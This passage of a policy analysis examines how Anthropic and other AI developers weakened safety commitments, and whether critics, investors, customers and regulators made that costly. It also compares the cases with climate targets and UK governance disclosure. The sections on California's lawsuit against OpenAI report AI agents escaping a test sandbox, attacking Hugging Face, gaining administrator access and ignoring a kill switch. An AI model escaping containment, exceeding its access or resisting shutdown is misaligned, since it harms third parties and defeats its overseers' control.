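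Some safety researchers broke with Anthropic later in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent ones had done so by November, some because they thought the company was pushing the industry towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their more capable successors. That complaint is about what the company was building. The end of the pause commitment may have added to it, but nobody has shown that ending the commitment caused any of the departures.

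By Anthropic's own account, weakening a safety commitment would most plausibly hurt the company's recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, and that rivals copied such practices once candidates mentioned them. If he is right, giving up a well-known practice should make hiring harder. But candidates who care about safety compare Anthropic with other developers, most of which had never made such a strong promise.

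The clearest harm to Anthropic is that people now discount its promises. When Thomas wrote in 2026 that the company was "committed" to publishing certain risk information, Habryka objected to the word and suggested "intending" instead. Mowshowitz also says he no longer wants to hear the company use the word "committed". This matters if Anthropic needs to be believed, for example when it offers to slow down if a rival does too. But several of the harshest critics said they had expected the reversal all along. They already had little trust in Anthropic, so the next weakening may do less damage to its reputation with them.

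Karnofsky thinks this kind of punishment does harm. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is bad in itself, because otherwise companies will be afraid to admit mistakes. Mowshowitz replies that the anger was the only means of enforcing the promise.

Both of them describe real effects. If readers forgave every change that came with a decent argument, a promise would bind a company only until it found such an argument. But companies would promise less if readers punished every loosening, and Karnofsky gives direct evidence of this. He writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy if he had known that people would treat revisions as dishonourable.

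### The Pentagon dispute

The reaction to version 3.0 is very hard to isolate because, in the same week, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until Friday to roll back limits on how the military could use Anthropic's models. Duffy and Eadicicco report that the company otherwise risked losing a $200 million contract and being put on what was in effect a government blacklist. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on AI-controlled weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

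The dispute probably didn't cause the change. Karnofsky had been pushing for it since February 2025, and Thomas says drafts close to the final text had circulated widely among staff for at least three months. But the board approved the change only shortly before publication, and Duffy and Eadicicco could not establish whether it was connected to the dispute.

The dispute surely affected how people responded. AI researchers praised the company's stand on the day it announced the weaker policy, and even Mowshowitz gave it credit for defending what it believed in. People who were angry about the pause commitment therefore had a new reason to support Anthropic, and reporters had a more dramatic story to cover. The dispute could also have increased criticism of the company, because readers who saw both headlines might have assumed it was giving in to the government. Any change in sign-ups, job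 applications or sales that spring could reflect the dispute, the new policy or the latest models. Anthropic's business kept growing, so the weakening was not a commercial disaster, but it may still have done some harm.

### From February to December 2026

Anthropic revised the policy several more times without restoring the pause commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, has the same main sections as version 3.0. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists the changes since the previous report under five headings, none of which concerns a pause. The headings cover two capability thresholds, the dates and redaction of reports, and how the company governs and reviews them.

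Anthropic made some progress on its substitutes. One roadmap goal was to build an internal method for breaking its own biological and chemical safeguards that worked at least as well as its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says the company completed this on 6 October, almost three months early. This modestly supports Karnofsky's claim that achievable public goals get work done, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that in October the company also added a plan to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027.

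On 30 November, Anthropic did something close to what its old policy would have required. It delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January and held back the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said the company had raised the safety and security standards it had to meet before training, and needed at least six weeks to meet them. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

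The delay also tests Kaplan's February argument that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models. Nine months later, Anthropic postponed training without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry whose American leaders are often only a few months apart. So a leading company can withstand a short delay by itself. But the old policy might have required a delay lasting years, and six weeks can't show whether Anthropic could have survived that.

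Anthropic returned to its earlier practice for one model without reinstating the commitment behind it. In February 2025 its policy prohibited training a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. In December 2026 it could end the delay whenever it judged that it was ready. Amodei still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, can't find an explanation of how the company would reach that conclusion or why it would then stop.

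Criticism may have contributed to the delay. More than 100 people had protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. Nolan links Amodei's proposals on recursive self-improvement to such concerns. Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers could use a significantly stronger model to help build the next one, and Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait itself. But the protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, not the return of the 2023 policy. There had also been alarming incidents that summer, in which AI agents under test broke into other companies' systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and called it proactive.

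There is better evidence that criticism did not change Anthropic's mind about version 3.0 itself. In October, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode published nine complaints about the company, including the end of the pause commitment, which had prompted the criticism eight months earlier. Amodei replied at length. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei agreed that the company could have handled three of the nine better, but defended version 3.0 as necessary for flexibility.

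### Did the law prompt the explanation?

California's justification duty was probably not the reason Anthropic published a long explanation with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, although the duty had been in force for almost eight weeks. In its announcement, Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and says that it meets its legal requirements through public documentation that includes its separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic also explained the change the day it was made, although the law would have allowed 30 days, and it had published an announcement for its October 2024 revision, before California had any such duty.

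Six days after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic revised the risk tiers in its compliance framework. It explained the revision in about a sentence, compared with the more than 14,000 words it had written on the policy it calls voluntary.

The most likely explanation is that Anthropic wrote for the people who were paying attention. Journalists, researchers and its own employees knew about the pause commitment and would have demanded reasons whether or not a law required them. Few of them were reading the compliance framework. A legal duty should matter most for a document that gets so little attention, but it produced very little in this case.

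Calvin also criticizes the compliance framework. He says it is weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and contains nothing binding on the models Anthropic uses internally. Mowshowitz concludes that the company will write one submission for the law and a different one "for real". Amodei again defends the arrangement on grounds of flexibility, and there is a reasonable case for it, since a company may promise more in a voluntary document if a prosecutor can't enforce every line. But it also lets a developer keep its most ambitious promises out of the document that the justification duty covers. California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk should still cover what the company says about either document.

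Karnofsky offers some evidence that having to explain a change can deter it. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse in May 2025, it published a report on how they worked. Since then, he writes, employees who were considering exemptions or adjustments have often pointed out that the company would have to explain them in its next update. He thinks this discourages changes that add risk but doesn't rule any out.

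That is almost exactly how supporters hope a justification duty will work. But the account is one insider's recollection, and he helped write the report and favours reports of this kind. The decisions also concerned how to operate a safeguard, not whether to rewrite the framework. The conditions he describes were favourable too. Employees raised the point before the company had decided, and the change was small enough that the company might drop it to avoid publishing an awkward paragraph. Neither was true of the pause commitment by the time Anthropic announced its decision.

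### Changes that drew less attention

Anthropic had already weakened its pause commitment in October 2024. Under the original policy, it could loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor's recklessness threatened imminent global catastrophe. Version 2.0 replaced this with a much broader exception for any developer, including an ordinary competitor, that was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

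*Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* announced version 2.0 as a significant update that reflected practical experience and drew on risk management in other high-consequence industries. Few people seem to have understood the change to the exception. In 2026, many still believed that the promise to pause was unconditional, and Williams and Freund criticize Anthropic for not correcting them.

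The earlier weakening also made the later one easier to defend. Williams and Freund say they were less troubled by the end of the pause commitment partly because the exception had always made it conditional. The commitment was always conditional, but the exception was very narrow until October 2024. A developer that widens an exception and later drops the rule can then say that little has changed. Someone who compares each revision only with the previous version will underestimate how much the company has weakened its commitment.

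A second promise from 2023 was dropped in a similar way. Anthropic had promised to define its fourth safety level, including tests to show when a model was approaching it, before reaching the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections as a precaution, and a journalist pointed out that it hadn't published those tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and referred to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked. The main version history didn't explicitly mention the promise's removal, but a linked redline did discuss it.

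The report came about seven months after the change, and the journalist noticed the change only because a new model had made the old promise relevant. The company answered questions but did not reinstate the commitment. A copy of the article on a forum popular with people interested in AI safety drew seven comments, one of which complained that every other developer was far worse.

The reaction to OpenAI's April 2025 revision is harder to assess because there is little record of it. The company openly disclosed a new competitor clause, which resembles the exception Anthropic had adopted six months earlier. OpenAI's clause applies only once a rival has released its system, whereas Anthropic's could apply when a rival was merely close to a threshold. The journalist who wrote about Claude Opus 4 a month later listed recent cases of corner-cutting across the industry. He included a report that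 OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, but not the new clause.

One omission is weak evidence, and other reporters may have given the clause more attention. But it fits a comment that a reader left on Mowshowitz's post a year later, complaining that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more than they punished OpenAI for not taking safety seriously. OpenAI had added a condition to a framework that few people regarded as a serious promise, whereas Anthropic had much more credibility to lose because it had told recruits and critics that it would stop if it had to.

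## Whether investors, customers and regulators have made weakening costly

Critics embarrassed Anthropic when it ended its pause commitment, but few of them had a contract to cancel or shares to sell. Investors, customers and regulators can cost a developer money directly. In the model of a developer's choice, S is everything the developer loses when people notice that it has weakened a commitment, and these groups would have to impose most of that loss.

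### Funding and revenue after the weakenings

Anthropic's revenue grew very quickly after the company dropped the commitment in February 2026. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. These figures imply about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second.

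Investors were keen on Anthropic too. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of that. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that estimates of the company's value ranged from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion before its shares began trading in November. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* puts its value at around $4 billion in 2023, when it first promised to pause. Most of the $80.7 billion net loss that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026 also came from investors' enthusiasm. Mowshowitz explains that the company had to revalue notes it had issued because its shares had become more valuable.

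In April 2025, OpenAI weakened its commitment to outside testing and added a competitor clause, and it had no obvious trouble raising money afterward. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Growth this fast could hide a large loss. If customers who disliked Anthropic's new policy had withheld 2% of what it would otherwise have earned in the second quarter, its revenue would have risen to $11.6 billion instead of $11.8 billion. Nobody outside the company could have detected that loss of about $240 million, which is more than twice the S of 100 in the model if one unit stands for $1 million. To find the real cost, we would need to know how Anthropic would have done in the same months with the commitment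 still in place.

The revenue figures are more useful for estimating what a developer gains by weakening a commitment. Anthropic earned about $183 million a day in the third quarter. If holding back a model for three months cost it 5% of its revenue in that time, it would lose $840 million, more than three times the hypothetical loss from unhappy customers. So a reaction that would have deterred a company when it was small in 2023 may not deter it now.

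### What investors can see and do

Anthropic filed its S-1 prospectus with the US securities regulator on 26 October. It devoted 93 of the 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which could lead to incidents, intervention by regulators or a damaged reputation. It also warned that it could suffer if it failed to manage safety risks, and that other companies might not adopt similar measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the filing also lists the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation as risks.

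The warnings that reporters picked out concern safeguards that fail or arrive too late. Promising less is a different sort of risk, because the company chooses it and some investors might welcome it. The 93 pages of warnings are also weak evidence of what management fears most. Companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, as Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. They have a legal reason to, since investors find it harder to sue over a danger they had read about before buying.

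Shareholders who object when a company weakens its safety commitments can sell their shares, but they may not be able to reverse the decision. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as leaving the founders largely in charge through a special class of share, and as letting them overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the employees side with them. Anthropic itself warned that voting shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers (Jarvis, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*). This arrangement protects the founders both from shareholders who want stricter commitments and from those who want the company to drop the ones it has.

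Alphabet (Google DeepMind's parent), Meta and Microsoft have had public shareholders for much longer. Those shareholders can propose resolutions on AI safety, which are usually advisory. Microsoft gives each share one vote, but the founders of Alphabet and Meta hold shares with extra votes, enough to block almost any proposal they dislike. When they oppose a resolution, the overall result therefore understates support among other shareholders, and recalculating it without the founders' votes is more useful. A resolution asking the board to explain a weakened framework would largely repeat California's requirement to justify the change, but the vote would also show the board how many investors were dissatisfied.

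### How an event study would work

Share prices could give a quicker reading than votes. An event study tests whether a company's shares moved unusually around an announcement. The researcher first works out how the shares normally follow the market, using perhaps 200 trading days before the event:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here α is the shares' average daily drift and β is how strongly they respond to the market. The abnormal return is the part of the movement that this relationship doesn't explain:

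abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Suppose a listed developer has an α of zero and a β of 1.2. On the day it announces a weakening, the market falls by 1% and the developer's shares fall by 3%. The expected return was −1.2%, so the abnormal return is −1.8%. If the shares' abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5% on ordinary days, −1.8% is within the usual range. The abnormal return would have to be roughly −3% to be distinguishable from chance.

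For a company worth $1.5 trillion, 3% is $45 billion. The hypothetical loss of $240 million would be 0.016% of its value, far too small for an event study to detect. Combining many announcements helps because the random movements partly cancel out. With the same volatility, detecting an average fall of 0.5% would require about 36 separate announcements. When Zhu counted, developers had published only 19 revised versions in total, several of them at companies with no listed shares.

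Another difficulty is that share prices reflect the net effect of a change. If a weakening costs a developer $200 million in lost customers but brings in $800 million from earlier releases, its shares should rise. The share price movement is therefore a poor measure of S, but it is arguably the right measure of whether investors deter weakening, because executives who care about the share price will also look at the net effect.

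Meta's April 2026 revision is probably the best candidate for a first study, because Meta was already listed and its changelog plainly disclosed the weaker response to high-risk models. Silent changes are much harder to study because investors can't react to changes they haven't noticed, and the right date to study may be the day a journalist finds the change. When Anthropic published version 3.0, its shares were not listed and the Pentagon dispute was going on that same week. Rough prices do exist for unlisted companies. Mowshowitz used prediction markets to estimate that Anthropic's value fell by about 4% on its third-quarter results, but these markets are a noisy substitute for a listed share.

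Anthropic's share price cannot reliably show how investors reacted to its 30 November decision to delay training, because the shares had traded on only six days before the announcement, too few to establish how they normally move. The decision would otherwise have helped test how investors respond when a developer becomes more cautious. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, so the news should have surprised investors who read the prospectus the same way.

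### Customers and what they ask for

A corporate customer is more likely than a member of the public to get answers to its questions about a framework and its justification. Its contract could also require the developer to keep a particular commitment for the length of the contract, or to give 60 days' notice before weakening it, and let the customer leave early if the developer did not comply. A government department could ask for the same terms when it invites bids. The developer would then know which sales it could lose, and the customer's lawyers would have a reason to read every revision.

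Insurers have an even stronger motive to discourage weakening, since they pay when a safeguard fails. CBS News reported that Anthropic told investors it could face lawsuits over harm from its models and might not be able to get adequate insurance. An insurer could offer a developer better terms for keeping its outside testing and withdraw them if the testing stopped. To set the price, though, the insurer would need to know how much outside testing reduces the chance of a claim, and there are few past losses to learn from.

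The customers with the most bargaining power may be the least likely to use it to discourage weakening, since they or a related company have weakened commitments of their own. Two customers account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic, and are widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft. SpaceX and xAI are both Elon Musk's companies, and xAI dropped both of its numerical limits on deployment in June. Microsoft revised its own framework in February, and by Zhu's count more than two-thirds of its changes to existing commitments weakened them.

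Anthropic told investors that people who use Claude on their own often recommend it at work, so a poor reputation among them could eventually affect corporate sales. But people who recommend Claude to an employer usually judge it by how well it does the work, and weakening the safety framework doesn't make it worse at that.

The slowdown in Anthropic's growth in the third quarter is consistent with this. Mowshowitz attributes it to unpopular Claude models, an impressive new OpenAI model and data-retention problems with another Anthropic model, and he mentions claims of a seasonal dip. He doesn't mention the framework. Data retention is a company policy too, though, so customers do seem to care about a supplier's policies when these affect their own data.

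The best-documented demand from a buyer came from the Pentagon, which wanted fewer restrictions. The $200 million contract at stake equaled only 1.2% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year, so Anthropic could afford to lose it. The threat to label the company a "supply chain risk", a term the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries, was more dangerous because the label could also have driven away other companies that work for the military.

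The dispute shows that a powerful customer can make it expensive for a developer to keep a restriction. It doesn't show that a buyer has forced a developer to weaken its safety framework, because the dispute was about how a customer could use the models, and a framework mostly governs what a developer does before it trains or releases them. Anthropic kept its restrictions in that dispute, which is some evidence that a company can resist such a customer when little revenue is at stake and its stand is popular with staff and the public.

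### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Regulators can demand documents and take a developer to court. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, did both to OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, after an incident in July. OpenAI was testing experimental models in a supposedly isolated environment when AI agents running on them got out, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which Bonta filed on 16 November. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

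Bonta's case is about the gap between what OpenAI said and what it did. He alleges that the company assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and admitted to his office losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

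The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state base a claim on the breach of another statute. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits it made from them, which could cost far more than SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million.

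The case concerns a promise OpenAI allegedly broke, not one it openly weakened. An earlier complaint, made under SB 53 itself, also concerns an alleged breach. Fortune (2026) reported that in February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

In a press release about its subpoena to OpenAI, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Attorney General's office said it was monitoring whether the AI industry complied with California law. It mentioned an investigation into sexually explicit images that people had made with xAI's model Grok, but no inquiry into a revised framework or a justification. xAI's June revision would be an obvious subject for one, since the company seems to have missed the deadline for publishing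 a reason.

The advocacy group ARI has pointed out that the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions to find violations of SB 53. The public can't yet see how many whistleblowers have come forward. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the Attorney General's annual reports on what employees have told the office are not due until 1 January 2027 onwards, and they will contain only anonymised totals.

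OpenAI's response to the subpoenas suggests that a justification would be hard to investigate. Bonta alleges that the company sent little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). If his office struggles to get internal records after a serious attack, it may not try very hard to get them over a change from "will" to "may" in a safety commitment.

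California also has reasons to be lenient with the industry. AI investment helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to budget projections cited by the Los Angeles Times, and President Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety. Neither reason stopped Bonta from suing.

The EU's AI Office is better placed to question a revision because it receives the changelog and the unredacted text. For example, the Office could ask xAI why it removed its numerical limits and whether the new text is still "state-of-the-art". But if the exchange stayed confidential, it would not create the publicity that might discourage xAI's rivals from making the same change.

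### Which reasons create legal exposure

A published reason becomes risky for a developer when someone can show that it is false. The developer could face action under California's ban on false statements or under general consumer law, as in Bonta's case against OpenAI. Other states have similar laws, and the Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI, alleging that it falsely assured users its product was safe. Shareholders may also sue a publicly listed developer, and lawyers in such cases often use event studies to show how much the share price moved when the truth came out.

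The exposure depends heavily on the kind of reason the developer gives.

| Reason for the weakening | What could show it to be false | Likely exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Our tests showed that the safeguard made no difference | The test records, or the lack of any | High |
| Our new monitoring is just as effective | An incident, and messages showing that staff had doubts | Low at first, high after an incident |
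| Competitors already offer models that are just as dangerous | Tests showing that the company's own model is much worse | Low if the models really are similar |
| We can't afford to do this while competitors do not | Very little | Very low |

By these ratings, which are a rough judgement, a developer takes a larger legal risk if it gives evidence or reassures readers that they are still safe than if it says frankly that it is lowering its safeguards because of competition. The frank statement reassures nobody, so a court would find little in it that is misleading. Anthropic's argument that it should not bind itself while rivals race ahead is largely of this kind. Critics would struggle to call it a lie, even if they think it is a bad reason for ending the pause commitment.

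A frank justification still carries legal risk. American courts do not treat common practice in an industry as proof of reasonable care, so "everyone else does it" may fail as a defence if someone is hurt. A candid explanation can also help prove what a company knew. Bonta argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable partly because OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. If a developer wrote that it could no longer afford a safeguard that reduced a serious risk, lawyers would quote that sentence after an accident.

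The model left out this delayed cost. If p is the chance that an incident later makes the weakening matter, and L is the resulting loss from lawsuits, lost business and new restrictions, the developer should add p × L to the expected cost of the change. With invented values of 2% for p and $5 billion for L, this adds $100 million, equal to S in the first example. Executives may still give it little weight, because the gain from an earlier release comes this quarter, while the incident may never happen or may happen after they have left.

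### Changes after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. On 21 August, it called on California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once fought (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). By then it was also rewriting its own safety rules because of the breach. It later paused training when an agent bypassed several safeguards and did not respond to a "kill switch" (Tom's Hardware, *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*).

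Politicians also acted quickly. Governor Newsom ordered faster oversight of AI, including research into a kill switch, and signed two bills meant to strengthen safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Florida's Attorney General asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversaw it.

By contrast, months of criticism did not persuade Anthropic to restore the pause commitment it had ended. The comparison is imperfect, because the two companies differ and a break-in is much more serious than a change of policy. But it suggests that incidents have put far more pressure on developers than announced weakenings have.

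When an AI developer weakens a safety commitment, it raises the chance of harm by an amount that nobody can measure, and usually no particular person or company has suffered a loss they could sue over. A break-in, by contrast, has a victim and a date, and prosecutors can bring a case about it under ordinary law.

Outside pressure may not be the whole explanation, though. The breach gave OpenAI reason to tighten its rules even if nobody outside was angry. The company called it a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents could now work around technical controls, the Los Angeles Times reported. Bonta alleges that agents also obtained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. OpenAI probably responded both to what it learned about its models and to outside pressure, but it would take internal records to show how much each mattered.

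Rewriting the rules does not necessarily strengthen them either. OpenAI could write stricter rules for testing environments and looser ones elsewhere, much as the developers in Zhu's study often added new commitments while weakening old ones.

OpenAI asked for specific amendments that would also bind its competitors. It wants developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents while training or evaluating them. This would fill a gap, because the breach triggered no disclosure rule under the existing law, according to Politico's reporting as Constantin relays it. Monitoring would also be the kind of substantive requirement that SB 53 mostly lacks. OpenAI defines a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That definition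 would exclude an attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, although the company separately asked for stronger protection of internal security controls.

These proposals concern monitoring and security, so they would leave the justification duty as it is.

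## Evidence from other fields where a promise may be weakened with an explanation

California's justification duty took effect in January 2026, and AI developers have revised their frameworks too rarely since then to show whether it works. Researchers have had much longer to study companies in other fields that backed out of promises. A company that sets a climate target writes its own promise, as an AI developer does, but can often drop it without explanation. A British listed company has to explain any departure from the national governance code, but it didn't write the code. American companies that write ethics codes are the closest match, because they have to disclose when they change their own code or make an exception to it. The evidence from these fields is mostly discouraging. The best evidence in favour of disclosure comes from American mines, whose owners hadn't promised anything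 but had to disclose their safety records to investors.

### Climate targets that expired in 2020

Finnair, Finland's national airline, had a target for cutting its emissions by 2020. When that year arrived, the target didn't appear in the airline's financial statements, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Finnair had set two other targets, to roughly halve its carbon emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

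Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, tracked the outcomes of substantial emissions targets that ended in 2020 at 1,041 companies. Their data came from CDP, which collects companies' own climate reports. They counted a target as achieved if the company reported reaching it, as failed if the company's final report showed that it had fallen short, and as disappeared if the company stopped reporting on the unmet target before its end date but still took part in CDP's survey.

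| | Achieved | Failed | Disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 633 | 88 | 320 |
| Companies that issued a press release about the outcome | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Companies whose outcome the media covered | 48 | 3 | 0 |

Some companies reported missing their emissions targets, but more than three times as many let a target disappear without reporting the result. Some of these had replaced the target with a more ambitious, later one, and as a group they had cut their emissions about as much as the companies that achieved their targets, so they weren't all hiding failures. But of the disappeared targets whose results the researchers could work out from reported emissions, 63% would have been missed. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% happened in 2020.

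Even companies that reported a failure to CDP usually left it out of their sustainability reports. The researchers found reports for 78 of the 88 companies, and only 26 acknowledged the failure. Sixteen used a plain word such as "failed" or "missed".

Jiang and her colleagues then looked for consequences, but found no unusual change in the companies' share prices or trading volume in the three days around the news. They also found no significant change in shareholder proposals on the environment, the tone of media coverage or environmental ratings, although one rating agency did give lower scores to companies that had missed an easy target. By contrast, companies that announced a target got better coverage and higher ratings, so a company could gain by making a promise and lose very little by breaking it.

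The share-price result doesn't rule out a small reaction from investors. Assuming the 1.5% daily volatility used in the earlier event-study example, a study of 88 companies could detect an average three-day fall only if it was larger than about 0.55%.

The three failures that the media covered were at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing company Gildan Activewear, all of which had admitted the failure in their own reports. Over the 12 trading days around the articles about them, Kraft Heinz's shares did worse than expected by 5.8% and FedEx's by 4.2%, and both companies faced environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Either fall could be chance, because a typical 12-day movement is about 5% with the same assumed volatility, and Jiang and colleagues present the two companies only as case studies. They are more worried that the public may punish companies that admit a failure more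 harshly than companies that hide one.

This is an argument for a justification duty, because a duty that applied to everyone would also force companies that now stay quiet to explain themselves. The climate record mostly covers cases where nobody had to give a reason. Similarly, xAI revised its framework four times, and Zhu could find no published account of the changes.

In one contrary finding, companies in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure achieved their targets less often and quietly dropped more of them. The researchers suggest that when companies face more pressure to meet a target, dropping it quietly may harm them less than missing it. Another possible explanation is that companies elsewhere overstate how many targets they reach. Comparing countries can't show which explanation is right, because the countries differ in many other ways. But if pressure does lead companies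 to drop targets, a disclosure rule with gaps, such as California's exemption for immaterial changes, could encourage companies to use those gaps.

Media coverage seems to have helped. Companies whose emissions received more coverage met their targets more often and let fewer disappear. This is also only a correlation, and large, well-run companies may both attract more coverage and find their targets easier to meet.

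### Reasons for departing from the British governance code

The United Kingdom has run the best-known system of comply or explain since 1992. Its Combined Code, in force from the end of 1998 until 2004, set standards for how listed companies should be run. For example, non-executive directors (who don't work in the company's management) should make up at least a third of the board, and executives should have contracts or notice periods of a year or less. A company could depart from any of these standards if it published its reason, and the code left shareholders to judge whether the reason was good enough.

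*Corporate Governance in the UK* (Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno, 2005) examines the annual reports of 245 large non-financial companies over the life of this code. It checks eight provisions in each report, for a total of 10,288 cases in which a company could comply or depart. Average compliance with a provision rose from 76.7% in the first year to 91.4% in the last, and the share of companies that met all eight rose from less than 10% to 56%.

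A duty to explain can coincide with much better behaviour. Compliance rose most on the two provisions that were new or much stricter than in the previous code. The share of companies with one-year contracts rose from 35% to 80%, and the share with a senior non-executive director to hear shareholders' concerns rose from 57% to 92%. This suggests that the code itself made a difference, but the study had no comparison group of companies outside the code, and the collapse of the American companies Enron and WorldCom in 2001 and 2002 increased the pressure for better governance everywhere.

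The explanations were much less impressive. Companies gave no reason for 17% of departures, although the code required one. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues sorted the other reasons by whether they contained anything specific and verifiable about the company. Companies explained roughly 20% of departures specifically and 60% in general terms. Reuters wrote in 1999 that it considered a senior non-executive director "unnecessary at present", a reason any company could give in any year. GlaxoSmithKline, which gave its executives two years' notice, explained in 2002 that it needed such contracts to protect its intellectual property and compete for staff around the world, and described the non-competition and confidentiality clauses in them.

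The researchers didn't judge whether a specific reason was a good one, so even two in ten may be too high. Their test is easy to apply to AI developers. Anthropic said it revised the risk tiers in its compliance framework to fit its "evolving threat models", which is a general reason because any developer could say the same about any change. Its long defence of ending the pause commitment was specific, whether or not it was convincing.

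The British companies most like these developers are those that complied with a provision and then stopped. In the whole sample, only one of them gave a specific reason other than a passing circumstance, such as a chief executive's resignation. Most gave no reason. They may not have had a good one, or may not have bothered to publish it because no shareholder was going to ask. Either possibility is discouraging for a law that relies on published reasons.

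Shareholders did seem to pay little attention. Companies that complied or gave specific reasons returned about 5% more a year than companies that gave general reasons or none. After the researchers adjusted for the companies' size and the ratio of their book value to their market value, the gap exceeded 12%. This may look as if investors were punishing bad explanations, but the researchers draw nearly the opposite conclusion. Investors who noticed a warning sign would have sold the shares at once, and the lower price would have left little reason for returns to differ afterwards. A gap that large and lasting suggests that few investors were using the information. (It isn't a measure of what a good explanation is worth, since companies that explain themselves badly probably have other problems, and the researchers didn't adjust for momentum in share prices.)

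Morrison, a supermarket chain, departed from six of the eight provisions and had no non-executive directors, and it explained this badly or not at all. Shareholders apparently didn't object until the business began to struggle. In July 2004, after taking over a rival, Morrison issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, and three more soon followed. Its shares fell almost 40% behind the market over the following year. Shareholders then pressed for changes, and the company appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005.

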